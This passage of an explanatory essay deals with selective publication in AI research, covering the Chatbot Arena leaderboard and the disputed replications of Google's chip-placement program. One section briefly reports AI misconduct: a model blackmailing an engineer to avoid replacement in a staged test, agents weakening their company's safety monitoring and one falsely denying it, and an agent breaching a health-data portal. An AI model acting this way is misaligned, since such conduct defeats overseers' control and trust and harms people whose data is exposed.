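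The operators also said that they published a score only for the model a company released. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed by this answer, because a company could still test dozens of models, release the one with the best score and leave the others unreported. A month earlier, the operators had published a score for a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name, but the operators said in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

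The operators have since changed some of their rules. From July 2025 they promised to release all the votes behind the public rankings, according to the *Chatbot Arena Policy* of LMArena, which began as a university project and is now called Arena. That September they began marking the scores of privately tested models as "preliminary" until enough new votes had arrived, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer that wants an early score for a model must confirm in writing that it will release that same model.

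The leaderboard's operators did not adopt the two changes that would have most directly addressed selective publication. Singh and colleagues wanted the leaderboard to publish every score permanently, including those from private tests, and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. Under the April 2026 rules, developers may still test several versions, withdraw them and receive the results privately, but nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

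A reader who knows that Meta tested 27 versions can take the selection into account, as the policymakers in the philosophers' model could have if they had known how many studies the sponsor ran. The "preliminary" label helps less, because it shows that a developer tested a model privately but not how many other versions it tried.

### Embarrassing results that companies publish

AI companies also publish findings that make them look bad, which is the strongest evidence against a close comparison with Philip Morris and its secret Cologne experiments. Companies often release a new model with a system card or model card, which reports what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. In the card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic reported that in a staged test the model often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

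OpenAI has also published failures that happened outside staged tests. According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, by 16 October 2026 the company had described 19 cases of misbehavior by its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few days later, ABC News reported OpenAI's account of two agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's own safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, and OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

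These disclosures show that AI companies publish some unwelcome results and that their reviewers do not always insist on a positive tone. But they cannot show what share of such results the companies publish. The public would see the same list if OpenAI had found 19 serious cases and published them all, or had found 200 and published the 19 that outsiders were most likely to discover anyway. Some disclosures can also benefit a company by earning it a reputation for honesty, or by advertising how capable the misbehaving model is.

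Voluntary disclosure also lets the company choose the timing. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health-data portal in June 2026, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

Missing results are easier to notice when a company has promised to publish them whatever they show. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, apparently breaking promises to the US government and international bodies. Reporters could notice the missing card because they knew one was due, but they would have had no such clue if a company had quietly dropped a study of how its chatbot affects people's jobs.

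## Google's chip-design paper and the attempts to reproduce it

Researchers in California have spent several years trying to replicate Google's results from a machine-learning program that lays out computer chips. They had to use public circuits because Google has not released the chip designs it based its main claim on.

### Placing blocks on a chip

A chip can contain hundreds of large blocks called macros, such as memory, and millions of tiny circuits called standard cells. In macro placement, engineers decide where to put the macros while leaving room for the cells and the wires that connect everything. Long wires slow a chip and waste power, and crowded wires may not fit.

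Engineers can measure a chip's speed and power properly only after they have placed every cell and routed every wire, so placement programs aim at a quicker estimate. Google's program uses a "proxy cost", and lower is better:

proxy cost = wirelength + ½ × density + ½ × congestion

The program estimates the length of a connection by drawing the smallest rectangle around the points to be joined and adding the rectangle's width to its height. Density is how full the most crowded parts of the chip are, and congestion is how crowded the wiring is. A layout that scores 0.1 for length, 0.5 for density and 0.9 for congestion has a proxy cost of 0.8. The formula leaves out timing, which is whether signals arrive fast enough for the chip to run at its intended speed.

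In June 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described the program in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in *Nature*. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its attempts receive. The program places the macros on a grid one at a time. After the last one, other software positions the cells in clusters and calculates the proxy cost, and the program's reward is the negative of that cost. The program learns slowly from each attempt, as *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) points out.

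The researchers therefore stressed pre-training, or practice on earlier designs. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 preprint, reported that the program became faster and better as it worked on more chips. For the *Nature* paper, the researchers pre-trained it on 20 sections of Google's TPUs, the company's AI chips, and tested it on five other sections. They claimed that in under six hours it produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics".

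Google's researchers also claimed to beat two older methods. Simulated annealing, from the 1980s, makes random changes to a layout, such as swapping two macros. It keeps the improvements and occasionally accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. RePlAce, software developed at a university, treats the components as electric charges that push one another apart.

### What Google released

The *Nature* authors promised to share their code on reasonable request. In January 2022 Google posted much of it publicly, with one test circuit, a processor called Ariane that has 133 macros. Google did not release the TPU sections or its code for simulated annealing. It supplied two parts of the method, including the code that calculates the proxy cost, only as compiled programs, which people can run but not read. In 2024 it released a pre-trained model, but not the designs used to train it.

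*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) calls the method fully open-source and says that another Google team reproduced the original paper's results before the release. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) complains that neither the code nor the data was fully available. The two sides mean different things by "open". People outside Google can run the learning program but can't repeat the comparison between it and Google's engineers.

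Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, also found differences between the paper and the code. The paper gave the weights on density and congestion as 0.01 each, but the code used 1 and 0.5, and Google engineers recommended 0.5 for both. The paper also did not mention that the program's input included a rough position for every component, generated by commercial software. In a test on Ariane, the program's wires were 7 to 10 per cent shorter with these positions than when the researchers put all the components in one spot.

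Goldie and colleagues replied that the positions only helped even out the clusters of cells, and that piling everything on one spot produced absurd clusters. When they skipped the step on a section of a TPU, wirelength hardly changed. The San Diego group later repeated its own test with newer code and a different version of Ariane, and the positions gave no advantage there either. Goldie and colleagues should have described the step, but it probably does not explain their results.

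### The comparison inside Google

Satrajit Chatterjee, an engineering manager at Google, and several co-authors had already tested the program against stronger rivals. They improved simulated annealing by allowing more kinds of move and giving it a better starting layout. Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, reports that the improved annealing usually produced better layouts than Google's program, and in less time. The tests covered 20 TPU sections and 17 older public circuits from IBM. On one of the IBM circuits, the wires in Google's layout were 60 per cent longer than those in RePlAce's.

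Google did not let the team publish. An internal committee decided in February 2022 that the experiments did not support the manuscript's conclusions, according to a sworn statement that Goldie and colleagues quote. They say they gave the committee short scripts that made the program do much better than it had in the manuscript and beat the improved annealing. If so, Chatterjee's team had not run the program properly, at least on those circuits. But Chatterjee's legal complaint alleges that the committee's leaders reported to Jeff Dean, who had co-authored the *Nature* paper. Outsiders cannot check either account without the TPU sections.

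Google dismissed Chatterjee in March 2022. Colleagues whose research he was trying to discredit had accused him of harassing behaviour, according to Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design*. He sued, alleging that Google had punished him for objecting to misleading claims about the research. In July 2023 a judge let the case go forward without deciding whether the research was sound. Goldie and colleagues cite an investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee said he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it. The investigator worked for Google, the company Chatterjee was suing.

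### The San Diego test

Andrew Kahng, one of the San Diego group's leaders, knew the subject well but had a stake in it, because he had helped to create RePlAce. He had at first welcomed Google's paper in a commentary for *Nature*. The journal withdrew the commentary in September 2023, as Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reports.

The group worked out what Google's compiled programs did and wrote open versions. It then tested the method on six cases, made up of three public circuits in two manufacturing technologies each. Simulated annealing produced shorter wires than Google's program in five cases and a lower proxy cost in four, but Google's program had smaller timing violations in four. Human designers did better than the program on the final measures of chip quality for the two larger circuits. Annealing also had the lower proxy cost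 on all 17 IBM circuits.

Google engineers answered the group's questions, trained the program on one of the group's circuits and got similar results. Goldie and colleagues say the engineers confirmed only that they could run a simple example without pre-training. They also say the group ignored their concerns about computing power.

### The authors' objections

According to *Communications of the ACM*, Goldie and Mirhoseini, who had both left Google, objected in March 2023 that the comparison was unfair. The next year, they and Dean set out their case in full. The San Diego group then ran a second test to answer them and described it in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025 after two rounds of peer review.

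| | *Nature* paper | First San Diego test | Second San Diego test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU sections | None | Google's released model |
| Processes collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Manufacturing technology (smaller is newer) | 7 nanometres or less | 45 and 12 | 45, 12 and 7 |

The missing pre-training was a serious gap, since learning from earlier chips was the point of the method. On Ariane, the *Nature* team had found that an untrained program took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one could produce in six. The team compared the first San Diego test to judging AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, before it had seen a game of Go.

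But Google's own instructions had given outsiders little reason to think pre-training was essential. They said that training from scratch on Ariane gave results "comparable or better" than the paper's, and in June 2023 they still said that Google could not share the pre-trained model. Goldie and colleagues correctly point out that anyone could have pre-trained on other circuits, but a disappointing result could then have been blamed on the choice of circuits.

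They also objected that the group had stopped training too early. In the four cases with published training curves, the program had not yet settled. They thought older circuits were a poor test because wires become congested differently on newer chips.

### The second San Diego test

For the second test, the group doubled the length of training and reran the program when it failed to settle. The group did not match Google's computing power exactly, but it cited a 2022 paper in which Google researchers recommended a set-up with eight graphics processors and suggested that extra processes for collecting experience mainly save time. The group first checked its set-up on Google's version of Ariane. The pre-trained program reached a proxy cost of 0.761, slightly better than the 0.787 Google had posted, which is good evidence that the group was running the program correctly.

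The table gives each method's wire length as a percentage of the pre-trained program's, calculated from the group's results for 7-nanometre circuits. The lengths for the two versions of Google's circuit are estimates made before the wires were routed.

| Circuit | Macros | Simulated annealing | RePlAce | Commercial software | Human designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 133 | 87 | 90 | 83 | 116 |
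| BlackParrot | 220 | 82 | 76 | 69 | 73 |
| MemPool | 324 | 99 | 96 | 85 | 90 |
| Google's Ariane | 133 | 86 | 101 | 79 | 99 |
| Google's Ariane, four copies | 532 | 88 | 96 | 78 | 98 |

Annealing and Cadence's commercial software both produced shorter wires than Google's program in all five cases. Google's program clearly beat the human designers on wire length only in the first. When the older technologies are included, annealing produced shorter wires than Google's program in seven of nine cases. The group wrote that Google's program had smaller timing violations than annealing in six of the nine, but its own table shows five. The human designers had smaller timing violations than Google's program in all nine.

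The difference in wire length is too large to be due to chance. On one version of Ariane, the group ran the program without pre-training nine times and ran annealing ten times. Annealing produced wires that were 11 per cent shorter on average, while the program's wire length typically varied by only about 1.5 per cent between runs. Timing varied far more.

Timing may be so erratic partly because the proxy cost is a poor guide to it. When the group compared pairs of good layouts of Ariane, the one with the lower proxy cost had shorter final wires about 70 per cent of the time, but smaller total timing violations only about 55 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Goldie and colleagues had objected to a similar analysis in the first test because it left out layouts with high proxy costs. That omission can make a relationship look weaker than it is, but the comparison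 is still relevant because a chip company chooses among its best layouts.

The San Diego group tested the method as *Nature* described it, not the newest version, which uses better software to place the cells. The group also tried the newer version at a reviewer's suggestion, but reviewers later advised leaving those results out, so it posted them separately. The group had also improved its own annealing program since the first test. Using the improved program is a fair way to find out whether reinforcement learning beats the best alternative, but a weaker test of whether it beat the alternatives that Google's engineers were using in 2020.

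### Layouts in Google's own chips

The *Nature* authors' best evidence comes from inside Google. They report that Google used ten of the program's layouts in a TPU in 2020, 15 in the next and 25 in a third, called Trillium, plus seven in its Axion processor. Goldie and Mirhoseini named the program AlphaChip in *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) and called its layouts "superhuman". The chipmaker MediaTek has also extended the method for its own use.

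In May 2020 Google compared the program with two leading commercial products on 20 TPU sections. The engineer responsible for each section ranked the layouts without knowing which method made them, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. The program beat one product 13 to 4, with three ties, and the other 15 to 1, with four ties. It also produced the best layout more often than the human designers did. These margins are unlikely to be luck, and blind ranking guards against favouritism. But Google has not released the layouts, and the authors say the licences forbid publishing a comparison that names the products.

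Markov suggests that Google may have used inferior layouts in unimportant parts of the chips, because companies like to use their own inventions. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd. They say the TPU engineers took a long time to trust the program, and that Google cares much more about its chips than about a research paper. A bad layout would cost Google money, so the layouts were probably good, but annealing might have produced equally good ones for less. For one version of BlackParrot, the San Diego group's figures imply that renting the computers would cost about $2,100 for Google's program and $36 for annealing.

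### Markov's critique and *Nature*'s review

Markov found further weaknesses in the paper. It gave results for only five TPU sections, did not describe the human designers' experience, and claimed better timing although the program did not optimize for timing. The six-hour figure also left out 48 hours of pre-training. That omission matters to someone who places one or two circuits, but much less to a company that uses the same pre-training for dozens.

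He also alleged selective reporting and "likely data contamination", meaning that the program may have been trained on designs similar to those used to test it. He could not show this, because nobody outside Google can compare the training and test designs. His suspicion is not evidence of contamination, but it would be easy to check if Google released the designs.

Markov presented his article as a cross-check of separate teams' evidence. But according to Goldie and colleagues, he had co-authored one of the two critical studies he relied on, the Chatterjee manuscript, and did not say so. They add that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. His technical points do not depend on his employer, but readers could not tell that he was partly assessing his own work. By 2026 the article's publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery, had attached an expression of concern to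 the article while investigating its content and disclosures.

*Nature* had meanwhile reviewed the original paper. In September 2023 it warned readers that critics had questioned the performance claims, and Google replied that it stood by the results. A year later the journal removed the warning and published an addendum by the authors. Goldie and colleagues quote a letter in which a *Nature* editor wrote that there was "little that actually needs correcting". Markov objects that the addendum gave results for just one more secret TPU section. The review counts against the charge of misconduct, but it did not give other scientists a result they could rerun.

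### A replication without the original designs

None of the participants appears to have compared the dispute with tobacco research. Critics of the 16 Cities Study and Project MIX could reanalyse the tobacco companies' own measurements, but Google's critics had no data for the five TPU sections. They had to replicate the work on other circuits, so a different result does not necessarily mean that Google did anything wrong. A program trained on TPUs may work better on TPUs than on BlackParrot.

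Google also has ordinary commercial reasons to keep its chip designs secret. The San Diego group had to protect a manufacturer's secrets too, so it published its 12-nanometre results only as ratios. Goldie and colleagues say they asked more than ten times for files behind the group's 45-nanometre results and did not receive them. The group now says all its data are public.

Even with the files, it can be impossible to repeat an experiment exactly. The San Diego group could not recreate the clusters of cells from its first test because the software that made them gives a different answer each time. Google's program sometimes converged in one run and failed to in the next, on the same machine with the same settings. Computing power was a smaller obstacle. One run cost about as much as a good laptop, though the group needed dozens of them.

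The San Diego tests therefore failed to replicate the broad claim that the method beats older ones, but they do not show that Google's figures for its own chips were wrong. As of November 2025, the group knew of no published success by outsiders. Other researchers are still developing the approach, and *DiversePlace* (2026) treats the gap between the training reward and the quality of the finished chip as a central problem. Goldie and Mirhoseini now run a chip-design company, Ricursive Intelligence. According to the company's page at Sequoia Capital, their program helped design four generations of TPU.

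Google could settle much of the dispute by publishing its own best results on the public circuits, which would reveal no secrets. Patrick Madden, an academic who studies chip placement, told Communications of the ACM in 2024, "If AlphaChip does in fact work, Google could run the benchmarks themselves." Testing the original claim would still require the TPU sections. An outside engineer could perhaps run simulated annealing on them under a confidentiality agreement.
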